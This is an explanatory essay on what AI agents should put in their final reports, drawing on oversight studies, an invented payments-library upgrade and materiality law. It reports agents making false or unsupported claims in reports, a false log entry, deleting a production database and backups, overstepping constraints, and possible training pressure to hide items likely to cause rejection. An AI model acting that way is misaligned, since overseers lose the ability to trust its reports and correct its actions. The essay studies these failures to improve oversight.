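# What AI agents should report: materiality and information overload

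## What an agent has to choose between when it reports

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. Definitions vary slightly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents, counts any AI system that takes in information from its environment, reasons over it with some autonomy and acts toward goals a user has set. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires a software agent to plan on its own and use tools, and excludes programs that only auto-complete code. The user is the person who gives the agent its task and receives its report.

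Instructions never cover everything. A user who asks for a software upgrade does not specify the name of each new file, so the agent picks one, and now and then it also does something the instructions ruled out. A deviation is anything the agent changed, skipped or assumed that the user's instructions did not settle or that departs from them. The term is deliberately broad, covering a variable name as well as a deleted database. An assumption is a deviation in which the agent filled a gap in the instructions with its own choice. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), which presents a test of whether monitors can find consequential choices the user was never told about, lists both assumptions made under incomplete requirements and departures from instructions, all of which count as deviations here.

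Agents' deviations in real use fall into recognisable kinds. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, which edit files and run commands inside a software project. They used a language model to help extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38.33% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit constraint. For example, one developer wanted a small database change that would let a single column stay empty, and the agent produced a whole migration procedure. In 26.95%, the agent had misread the request, often because the request left a gap. One agent, asked for pagination, built a page that scrolls endlessly when the developer meant numbered pages. In 10.20%, the agent had gone beyond the scope of the task. These categories overlap.

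As an agent works, it leaves a trace, the step-by-step record of its actions. A coding agent's trace is long, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes it as tool calls with their arguments and results, interleaved with commentary in ordinary language. The final report is the message the agent gives the user when it stops work. The hard part of reporting is choosing what to include from the trace.

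### Why the final report is often all the user reads

Wang and colleagues write that people who use agents often have to choose between approving every step and letting the agent run until it reports a result. Approving every step gives up much of the time that delegation was meant to save. Users who let the agent run are away while it works and come back to a message. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, call that message "often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work". They add a second reader, a later agent that resumes the task in a fresh session with only the earlier record to go on.

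Yang and colleagues base this argument on how people organise delegated work; their own data are conversations, which do not show what a developer read. Dhanorkar and colleagues provide more direct evidence from interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. They found that most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did open the logs mostly glanced at them. When the agent finished, participants typically skimmed summaries of the changes, looked over test results and spot-checked the code. "The only thing that matters is the end", one of them said. Another, however, read and approved every line of code. Twelve of the 17 worked for one company, and the participants tended to hand over small tasks, which makes ignoring the trace less risky. We can only guess how they would treat an hour of unattended work, though a longer trace would probably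 not make them more inclined to read it.

Product design follows the same habit and probably strengthens it. Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code coding agent team, wrote on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny) that a change to the product hid the model's thinking from the screen "since most people don't look at it". This is a vendor's account of its own users, but it agrees with the interviews.

Laziness is a poor explanation for any of this, because a user supervising an agent has to keep a mental model of a large and varied stream of information while also pursuing a goal, granting permissions and thinking ahead to consequences (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). Even people who review traces or test the finished work miss errors, as *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) and *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) both report.

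### Omission and dilution

False sentences are a serious problem in agents' final reports. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). But even a report in which every line is true can give the user the wrong picture, in either of two ways.

A deviation is material if knowing about it could change what the reader does next. An omission is a material deviation that the final report does not mention. Dilution occurs when immaterial items in a report draw the reader's attention away from material ones. The reader may then miss a material item even though the report includes it. This makes dilution easier to excuse than omission, because anyone who complains afterwards can be shown the sentence they missed.

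An agent has to trade omissions against clutter because it cannot be sure which deviations are material. Materiality depends on what the user will do next, which the agent can at best guess well. Suppose the agent ranks its deviations by how important they look and reports everything above a cut-off. If it lowers the cut-off, it adds material items that had looked minor, but probably adds a larger number that really are minor. If it raises the cut-off, it removes clutter but also any material items it had underrated. Better judgement reduces both omissions and clutter. To a degree, so do triggers, which are properties, such as being irreversible, that put a deviation at the top of the report regardless of its other properties.

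Displaying an agent's trace involves the same trade-off. In the user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants felt overwhelmed by long lists of steps, but summarising groups of steps could hide errors in execution. Similarly, Claude Code's default display stopped listing each file the agent read. The list was clutter to most users, but one wrote on Hacker News that it had often shown when to interrupt and supply missing context. In reply, bcherny said that a "verbose" setting now restored the file paths and that a keystroke showed further detail.

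Yang and colleagues warn that training can push an agent toward omission if it rewards only the absence of false claims. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation, in seven places, but had added it in only six. An honest correction would keep the six real changes and flag the missing one. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, so it would score just as well under such a reward.

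### An invented example: upgrading a payments library

In an invented example, an online shop takes card payments through a payments library, a package of ready-made code. The user tells an agent to upgrade the library to its new version, keep the public interface unchanged and leave stored data alone. The public interface is the set of names and fields that other companies' programs use to exchange data with the shop. The agent works alone for an hour and completes the upgrade, making 40 deviations along the way.

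Twenty-eight of the forty items are routine choices about names and formatting. Seven are assumptions, counting only those that change how the software behaves, since even choosing a file name fills a gap in the instructions. Two are checks the agent skipped. The last three are serious. The agent deleted the only copy of a backup, gave wider permissions to an access token (a digital key that lets a program use a service), and renamed a field in the public interface. The deletion and the renaming broke the user's instructions, which didn't cover the token.

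None of the three is far-fetched. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that was doing a routine task at the company PocketOS and used a token issued for managing web domains that also allowed it to destroy live data. In roughly nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's production database and every volume-level backup. But serious damage was rare in the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues studied. In 90.50% of them, the developer lost only effort or trust, while 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse and 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. Their count leaves out whatever developers never noticed or silently fixed, but three serious changes in one hour's work would still be unusual.

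A report that lists everything, in the order in which it happened, runs as follows.

1. Named the working branch `payments-upgrade`.
2. Sorted the import lines in `checkout` alphabetically.
3. Changed single quotation marks to double ones in `checkout`.
4. Named the new helper function `build_charge`.
5. Wrapped lines longer than 100 characters.
6. Set the waiting time for the card network to 30 seconds.
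7. Renamed the variable `amt` to `charge_amount`.
8. Removed blank lines at the end of four files.
9. Moved two constants to the top of `refunds`.
10. Named the new settings file `payments.toml`.
11. Treated a missing currency code as euros.
12. Replaced tabs with spaces in `refunds`.
13. Renamed the variable `resp` to `response`.
14. Deleted the March backup of the payments database to free disk space; no other copy found.
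15. Put the settings in alphabetical order.
16. Added full stops to six comments.
17. Rounded amounts ending in half a cent to the nearest even cent.
18. Named the new error type `PaymentError`.
19. Aligned the comments in the settings file.
20. Set failed charges to retry up to three times.
21. Broke a long comment in `refunds` into two lines.
22. Renamed the test file `test_pay` to `test_payments`.
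23. Renamed the field `amount` to `amount_minor` in the public interface.
24. Renamed the variable `cust` to `customer`.
25. Used one date format in all log messages.
26. Recorded new payment times in universal time.
27. Skipped the partner-compatibility tests, which need a password.
28. Corrected a misspelling in a comment.
29. Named the test data file `sample_cards`.
30. Widened the access token's permissions from reading payments to issuing refunds as well.
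31. Indented the list of card types by two spaces.
32. Treated pending payments as unpaid.
33. Removed a commented-out line in `checkout`.
34. Capitalised the headings in the setup guide.
35. Skipped the refund test on the bank's trial server, which did not respond.
36. Renamed the variable `tmp` to `pending_refund`.
37. Wrote new error messages in English only.
38. Put one blank line between functions in `refunds`.
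39. Named the log file `payments.log`.
40. Wrote the change description as a bulleted list.

A user who reads every line will learn of all the deviations, but one who skims may well miss everything that matters. Eleven of the thirteen lines before the deleted backup concern names or formatting, which is enough to convince a reader that the list is safe to skip. The renamed field in line 23 will break the software of every partner that reads the old name, but it is listed between two other renamings that affect nobody outside the project. A user who misses that line could still find the change by inspecting the code. The deletion and the wider permissions may leave no mark in the code, so a user who misses lines 14 and 30 may be able to find them only in the trace.

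Here is the same work in three lines.

1. Deleted the March backup of the payments database to free disk space; no other copy found.
2. Widened the access token's permissions from reading payments to issuing refunds as well.
3. Renamed the field `amount` to `amount_minor` in the public interface.

This reader learns of the three serious changes within seconds and can act on them by asking the hosting company whether it kept a copy, narrowing the token, and restoring the field name. But the reader doesn't know that the partner-compatibility tests never ran, and may assume the rest of the interface is sound after restoring that one field. The reader doesn't know about the rounding change either. If the old library rounded halves up, a fee of 12.5 cents used to come out as 13 cents and now comes out as 12, and the first person to notice may be an accountant at the end of the month. The reader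 also can't tell from three lines whether the agent made three deviations or forty.

These three points are well chosen. The agent could have written instead that the upgrade was complete, that every test it ran had passed and that the code was ready for review. That report would be true and just as short, but it would omit all 40 deviations. Even the better version depends on the agent's judgement that the rounding rule, like the file names, could be left out, while the backup could not. That judgement is wrong for a shop that compares its fees with the bank's to the cent, and the agent could not have learned this from the user's instructions.

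## How well people catch problems in an agent's work

An omission does little harm if the user would have found the problem anyway. In the payments example, a user who reads the three-line report and then spots the new rounding rule in the code has lost a few minutes at most. So how much a final report needs to contain depends partly on what its reader is likely to find without help. The experiments on this question are few and small, but they all show that people miss a large share of the errors in agents' work and are often confident when they miss them.

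Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used Reddit posts to list 23 kinds of failure, then asked 73 experienced users of agents to read short scenarios and rate five kinds each. The failures that participants thought more serious were also the ones they thought harder to notice. These ratings are opinions, and people can't count the failures they never noticed. Thirteen of 16 raters had seen an agent flatter them or apologise too much in their own work, but only 5 of 17 had seen one bypass a security control. Bypassed controls may be rarer, but Mittal and colleagues suggest that users may also miss them, because flattery appears in the agent's messages, whereas a bypassed control may happen where the user isn't looking.

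### Reading the full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, reports three studies of how often people catch an agent's errors. Microsoft Research staff ran the studies with the University of Washington. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser, runs code and works with files.

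In the first study, participants saw a verbose trace that showed the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, regular screenshots and a final summary of the answer. Each participant ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant into an online shopping cart, save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to an alphabetical file, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Excluding runs that hit a time limit or a technical fault, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

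The agent and the user reached these results together, so a wrong result means that the agent made an error and the user did not correct it. Some users did not want to correct the error. One saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and thought five was probably enough. The participant whose pizza order failed had also asked for two side dishes. This participant read in the log that all three items were in the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. The log entry was false, and a reader can hardly be blamed for trusting it.

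The aquarium task is more instructive because the agent's most common error there was an assumption. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, so the answer depended on the price of a youth ticket. In six runs the agent could not find that price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. The correct answer was also debatable because the aquarium charged different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price.

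The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents have their own ticket prices. Two of the 12 participants found out, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. On a similar question about the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed that the visitors were residents. The difference seems to come from the two websites. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's site requires residents to tick a box, which the agent left unticked. A user could not have predicted from the instructions which assumption the agent would make.

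Users can't tell from a savings figure that one of the prices behind it was a guess, so those who look only at the answer have no reason to check the trace. Most of these participants worked from the answer: four concentrated on the final result, and four others investigated only when something in the output looked wrong. Even participants who suspected a problem didn't always check. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this rather defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway. If one sentence in the final report had said that the agent estimated the youth price, users wouldn't have had to search for this, though some might still have accepted the estimate.

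### Three ways to summarise the trace

The second study tested shorter displays. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and having to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. They saw the answer, a summary in one of three forms, and supporting screenshots. The full trace was also available beside these.

The flowchart display showed the agent's main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order. The citation display gave a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that the user could click to see the matching screenshots. The specification display listed requirements and assumptions, and showed little of the agent's process. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be correct, and it can usually be stated before the work begins. For example, if the user asked for the price of a train ticket on a Friday, the search must cover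 Fridays. The display ticked each requirement that the agent had met. The assumptions were decisions that affected the answer but were hard to foresee, such as assuming that a family buying a museum membership did not want to bring guests. The list of assumptions is the closest thing in the three studies to a report of deviations.

Each display came with three tasks of its own, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer.

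| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

Participants were most accurate with the specification display, but they also took the longest. They went back to the full trace more often with it, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from the trace or from the extra time. But time can't be the whole explanation, because when the answer was wrong, people were both quicker and more accurate with the citation display than with the flowchart.

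The comparison is still weak. The percentages for wrong answers are consistent with 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the best and worst displays would differ by only six judgements. The displays also had different tasks, so the errors shown with the specification may just have been easier to find. The times include any talking participants did as they worked.

Participants' written explanations of their decisions are probably better evidence than the percentages. Six of the 12 accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process looked sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done much the same. A flowchart encourages this kind of reasoning because it can show that the agent went to the right website and took the right steps in the right order, but an agent can do all of that and still misread a price. Six participants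 praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. Another ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two displays suggested confidence that the participant thought was unfounded.

Taking the process away also caused problems. Some participants found the specification disjointed and couldn't relate its items to what the agent had done. One said that an early mistake in a sequence of steps is a useful warning about later steps, and the citation display could obscure that warning by changing the order.

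### Higher confidence without more errors caught

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Users could click on a requirement or an assumption to see the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays this time, which removed the main weakness of the second study. They also asked participants to spend about five minutes on each answer.

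Accuracy was only slightly higher with the new display, with 37 of 48 judgements correct (77%) compared with 35 (73%) with the ordinary trace. The published averages are consistent with participants catching 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, although the paper does not make this calculation. If so, the new display did not help participants catch more errors, and its small advantage came from their rejecting two fewer right answers. Participants who did catch an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace.

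Confidence changed more. Among participants who missed an error, average confidence in their own verdict rose from 3.6 with the ordinary trace to 4.8 with the new display, on a seven-point scale. Participants who accepted an answer that was right averaged about 5 with the ordinary trace and 4.7 with the new display. People who missed an error were therefore less confident than those who were right to accept the answer when they used the ordinary trace, but this difference disappeared with the new display. The loss matters because a user's doubt may prompt a second look before they act. The size of the rise in confidence is uncertain, since it appears to rest on 11 missed errors with each display, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from almost nothing to very large.

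The clear list of requirements made people more confident in wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think false green ticks on the list might have contributed, although they did not run a version without ticks. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick beside it. The list then repeated the agent's mistake in a form that looked like an independent inspection. One participant complained that the ticks made the system seem completely certain.

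A list also directs attention to what is on it. Nine of the 12 participants checked parts of the task where a right answer was easy to recognise, such as the arithmetic, and people who did this sometimes missed an error elsewhere. One said they could verify individual facts but could not tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough. Another concluded that the results were correct because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense. This would be a fair inference if the list were complete and the agent had followed it, but the participant could not tell either from the list. Two participants, however, became suspicious when the display showed few or no assumptions, because they thought it had probably left something out.

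Experiments with chatbots have found similar effects. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding an explanation to a model's answer made people more likely to rely on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while the share of correct predictions went from 61.4% to 63.4%. Neither experiment involved an agent's final report, and judging a single answer is simpler than reviewing an hour's work. But these experiments make it less likely that the result of the third Microsoft study was due only to how it was designed.

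### Errors that pass the visible checks

In all three Microsoft studies, the user could consult a trace. In software work, people often have automatic tests that the code either passes or fails, which seem better than a trace. But finished work can still contain a silent defect, an error that passes the visible checks. The rounding rule in the payments example could easily be one if the shop's tests never include a fee that ends in half a cent.

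In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with the agent. Its code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the checks fail in two, and had a silent defect, which the checks missed, in the other two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to get the code to pass the checks before handing it over, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correctness.

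Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Average confidence was only slightly lower for missed defects than for resolved ones, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the code worked.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but this was often not enough. In one task, the agent's code had to add up a member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled amounts, and the planted defect made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the defect, and neither would a sensible test of cancelled charges. To find it, a user had to read the code or try something like a charge followed by an equal refund and see that the balance was not zero. In 23 cases, participants checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to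 "check" its work. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not see what it meant.

Those five cases matter for how agents should write final reports. An agent that pastes in the output of a failed calculation has given its user the evidence, but may still need to say that refunds are missing from the total.

Beginners resolved about 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of working with agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the defect, so the figures don't show that a slower review would have caught the defects they missed.

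Participants seemed to do better on silent defects immediately after a visible failure. They resolved 12 of 24 when the task came straight after one whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. One reading is that a failure makes people wary and a single success is enough to reassure them. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, but the evidence may be weaker than that, because only six people had the correct task in between and the tasks in the two groups were not all the same. Across the whole study, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

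Participants improved more clearly between the two halves of the session. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had actually performed, and in the second half they resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They ran extra checks about as often as before but targeted them better, and their confidence barely changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

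The overall rate of 39% should not be applied to other work. Rates on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so a different choice of defects would have produced a different average. Errors ought to be harder to find in real projects, which are larger than these tasks, but people also care more about real projects. One participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

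Still, the habit that let the defects through is common outside the laboratory. Many of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took passing tests as proof that the agent's code was correct. Some also treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, and reviewed the plan instead of the code. Others trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it looked right. When an agent's final report mentions only that every test passed, developers who take passing tests as proof tend to stop checking.

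### How much detail users want

People also seem to stop paying close attention before the final report arrives. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use the coding agent Cline to write a script that would find a particular spreadsheet and copy data from it. During planning, all four engaged closely with the task, and three carefully read the plan and the conversation that had led to it. While the agent was writing and running the code, two looked away from the screen. A third engineer made the remark in the paper's title when faced with the text the agent had produced. At the end, the engineers judged the work mainly by whether the spreadsheet was right. None could say afterwards how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

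Four people doing one task can't establish a general decline, and not knowing how many functions a script has does no harm in itself. Still, the pattern is plausible and agrees with what regular users of AI told Dissanayake and colleagues in interviews before the main experiment. One said they checked a system's work at first but stopped once the work proved good. Another rarely examined what the agent was doing unless something had stopped working. If this is typical, readers get the final report when they are least inclined to study it.

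People disagree about how much they want to be told. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) gave two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, to 31 people who had never used an agent, and set them tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. Some participants wanted to see only the finished product. Others wanted progress updates, which helped them supervise the agent and feel confident in it. Both groups had trouble with the logs because important events were hard to find in dense text that all looked the same. The problem was a lack of emphasis as much as the amount of text, so even users who want more detail need to see which parts matter.

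Preferences were just as divided in the second Microsoft study. Participants ranked the specification, the citation display, the flowchart and the full trace, and each was ranked first by at least one participant and last by at least one other. On average they liked the full trace least, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first because of its detail. People may want a complete record to exist without wanting to read it. If so, a short report that links to the trace would suit them better than either one alone.

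The same person may want different amounts of detail for different work. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues let agents "run wild" on prototypes whose design didn't matter. The developer who approved every line explained that in a large system, colleagues make decisions that depend on someone knowing exactly how the code works. An agent that adjusted its report to the user's general preferences without knowing what the work was for would get both cases wrong. People's preferences also don't show what helps them catch errors. Participants in the third Microsoft study liked and used the requirements and assumptions but didn't catch more errors.

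### What is known about length

None of these studies compares a report of three items with a report of forty. The Microsoft studies compared displays that differed in layout, content and links all at once, so we can't tell from them how many immaterial items it takes before a reader overlooks a material one. Dissanayake and colleagues varied the agent's work and whether the checks exposed its defects. Catalan and colleagues recorded what happened when a lot of text appeared, but had no group that saw less.

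The Microsoft displays were also better than an agent could reliably produce. A researcher prepared each list of assumptions by hand and had time to decide what to include. An agent would first have to recognise its own assumptions, and it might leave out the guessed ticket price. But the participants had only a few minutes and no personal stake in the answers. A parent about to buy aquarium passes might look harder, or might know at once that the family qualified for the resident price.

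The closest experiment on length concerns chatbots. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied a model's explanations across three lengths and asked people how likely its answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The longer explanations also contained more information, so even this experiment did not isolate the effect of length. Readers also assessed a single answer, whereas the reader of an agent's final report has to pick out the few items that call for action.

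No published study appears to have varied the length of an agent's final report while keeping its material items the same. An experiment based on the payments example could give every user a report listing the deleted backup, the widened token and the renamed field, vary whether the report also included none, some or all of the other 37 deviations, and record which of the three items each user acted on. For now, the case that dilution harms readers of final reports relies on their complaints about long traces and on evidence from neighbouring fields, which don't show whether the trouble starts at five items or at fifty.

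## Deciding whether a deviation matters

Even if researchers knew how many lines of a final report a user will read, the agent would still have to decide which deviations to include. Companies also have to choose what to tell shareholders, and doctors what to tell patients about an operation. Some were sued over their choices, so judges and accounting bodies have had to work out what makes a fact material.

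### What would matter to a shareholder

The main American definition of materiality comes from Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion for the Supreme Court in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a dispute over the sale of a company. National Industries bought 34% of the voting shares in TSC Industries and placed five of its people on TSC's board. The board then proposed selling TSC's assets to National. Before the vote, shareholders received a proxy statement, a document that explains what they are voting on. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts about National's influence and the terms of the deal. Federal rules bar proxy statements that mislead by omitting material facts, so the Court had to decide what "material" meant.

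The appeals court had counted any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. Marshall thought this standard was too low. Managers who feared being sued could respond by burying shareholders in an "avalanche of trivial information", which would not help anyone to vote sensibly. He instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. A reasonable investor would probably have to have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information, but nobody has to prove that it would have changed the vote. A case brief, LexPlug's *TSC Indus Inc v Northway Inc*, describes Marshall's standard as balancing the need for disclosure against the need to prevent information overload.

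Because the test refers to the total mix of information, materiality depends partly on what the reader already knows. Northway complained, among other things, that the proxy statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. But the statement did disclose National's stake, its five nominees among the ten directors, and the jobs those nominees held at National. Given those disclosures, Marshall could not say that the omission was obviously important. Similarly, an agent that has reported renaming a public field does not also need to report updating the name in the documentation.

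The facts missing from TSC's statement were settled, but *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned an event that might never happen. Basic Incorporated had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it was in talks with Combustion Engineering. After the merger became public, shareholders who had already sold their shares sued. Basic argued that merger talks were not material until the companies had agreed on the price and structure of the deal. The Court rejected this, and Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that materiality depends on weighing the probability of an event against its magnitude. A merger can be the most important thing that happens to a small company, so talks may be material even when they will probably fail.

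Blackmun also rejected the argument that investors need protection from uncertain news. He wrote that the materiality requirement exists to "filter out essentially useless information", not to treat investors like children who cannot grasp a probability. A skipped test is also uncertain news, because the agent knows only that something might be broken.

The comparison with companies does not extend to silence. *Basic* allowed companies to stay silent about a material fact unless another rule required disclosure, and secrecy during merger talks can benefit shareholders. A user rarely gains anything when an agent doesn't report a deviation.

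### Small amounts and small items

A percentage threshold can make materiality less vague, but it can miss small errors that matter. By the late 1990s, some companies and auditors used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% was immaterial. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (1999), the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, accepted a percentage as a first step but not as the whole analysis. A small error may turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' expectations, put the company in breach of a loan agreement, trigger a manager's bonus or conceal an illegal payment.

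For agents, the number of files or lines of code a deviation changed is at least as unreliable a test as 5% of profit. Sorting import lines alphabetically could change a hundred files without affecting anyone, whereas renaming `amount` in the payments example might change one line and stop every partner's software from working.

Auditors use a numerical cut-off, but they set it far below the level at which an error becomes material. Under International Standard on Auditing 450, auditors must list every misstatement they find unless it is "clearly trivial". This is a stricter test than "not material". A clearly trivial error is far smaller than a material one, and it is inconsequential both alone and together with others, whether judged by its size, nature or circumstances. If there is any doubt, the error goes on the list. The equivalent American standard, AS 2810, lets auditors choose an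 amount below which errors are clearly trivial, provided that such errors could not be material even in combination with others, including undetected ones.

Suppose an auditor decides that an error of €500,000 would be material for a company and treats anything under €25,000 as clearly trivial. The auditor then finds ten errors of €60,000 each, all of which overstate profit. Together they overstate it by €600,000, so an auditor who judged each error separately and never added them up would approve accounts that are materially wrong.

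An agent that judges its deviations one at a time can make the same mistake. Adding them up is harder for an agent, though, because deviations have no common unit like the euro. The best it can do is group deviations that affect the same thing and consider their combined effect. In the payments example, even the 28 naming and formatting changes together make the real changes harder to find in the code. A user who plans to review the code might want the agent to separate the two kinds of change. That could justify a single sentence covering all 28, but not a separate sentence for each.

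The International Accounting Standards Board, whose standards companies use in most countries outside the United States, goes further and treats clutter as a fault. In 2018 it defined information as material if "omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence" the decisions of a financial statement's main readers. The older wording was "could influence", which the Board feared people might read as covering almost anything. The definition was in the standard IAS 1 and is now in IFRS 18, which the Board issued in April 2024. IFRS 18 replaces IAS 1 for financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027, though companies may adopt it earlier.

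Under this definition, a report obscures information when it presents it in a way that affects readers much as omitting or misstating it would. The Board's examples include vague language, scattering information about one matter across the accounts, lumping unlike items together, and hiding material information among immaterial information so that readers can't tell which is which. By this standard, the 40-line report in the payments example obscures the renamed public field by burying it among immaterial items, even though the user could have found it on line 23. An agent that wrote "updated access settings" for the wider token permissions would be using vague language.

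### The reasonable reader and the particular reader

Accounting standards and securities law assume a reasonable reader because a company writes one document for thousands of people. An agent usually writes for one person, whose concerns may be unusual. Doctors are in a similar position, and two informed consent cases show how courts have dealt with it.

In 1959, a surgeon operated on 19-year-old Jerry Canterbury's back without telling him that the operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. Canterbury became paralysed the next day, after falling from his hospital bed, and never fully recovered. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court rejected medical custom as the standard for how much doctors should tell patients. Judge Spottswood Robinson wrote that a risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would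 likely consider it significant when deciding about the treatment. Both the chance of harm and its severity count, so a small chance of paralysis may be material when a larger chance of a headache is not.

Robinson was also wary of hindsight. To decide whether a warning would have made a difference, he asked what a prudent person would have chosen, because an injured patient will find it hard to give an unbiased answer. People who judge agents' reports need similar caution, because whether a deviation later caused trouble does not show whether it was material when the agent wrote the report. A fair judgment depends on what the agent knew, or could easily have found out, at the time.

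*Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a UK Supreme Court decision, gives more weight to the individual. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which created a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. She had told her doctors she was worried about the baby's size. Her obstetrician didn't mention the risk because serious harm to the baby was very unlikely and because she thought most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The Court kept the reasonable-person test but added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should reasonably know, that this particular patient would probably consider it significant.

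The obstetrician said nothing because she expected the information to change her patients' decisions, which is close to a definition of materiality. An agent rewarded in training for getting its work accepted could make the same mistake, because it would gain most from leaving out the items most likely to make a user reject the work.

*Montgomery* does not require doctors to tell patients everything. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed wrote that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information", and that percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material.

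The two cases suggest that an agent should start with what a reasonable user would want to know, then add whatever it knows, or "should reasonably know", that this user cares about. The instructions in the payments example don't mention bookkeeping. But if the agent had opened a script that compares the shop's fees with the bank's to the cent, it would have good reason to think that this user cares about rounding.

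### A test for agents

An agent can apply these standards by asking, for each deviation, whether learning about it would be reasonably likely to change what the user does next, given what they already know. After reading the final report, the user can accept the work, check something, undo a change, or ask for part of the work to be redone. If a user who knew about the deviation would still accept the work without doing anything else, the agent can leave it out.

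"Reasonably likely" excludes remote possibilities, which is also why Marshall rejected "might". The definition of a material item as one that *could* change what the reader does next has to be read the same way. Otherwise, every file name would count, because some conceivable user would always change it.

This test is less strict than it may look next to the one in *TSC*, which doesn't require that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. A shareholder has only a few ways to vote, so a fact can weigh heavily with them without changing their vote. A user can also decide to check something, and an item that merely gives them pause will often lead them to do so, which is enough to pass the test.

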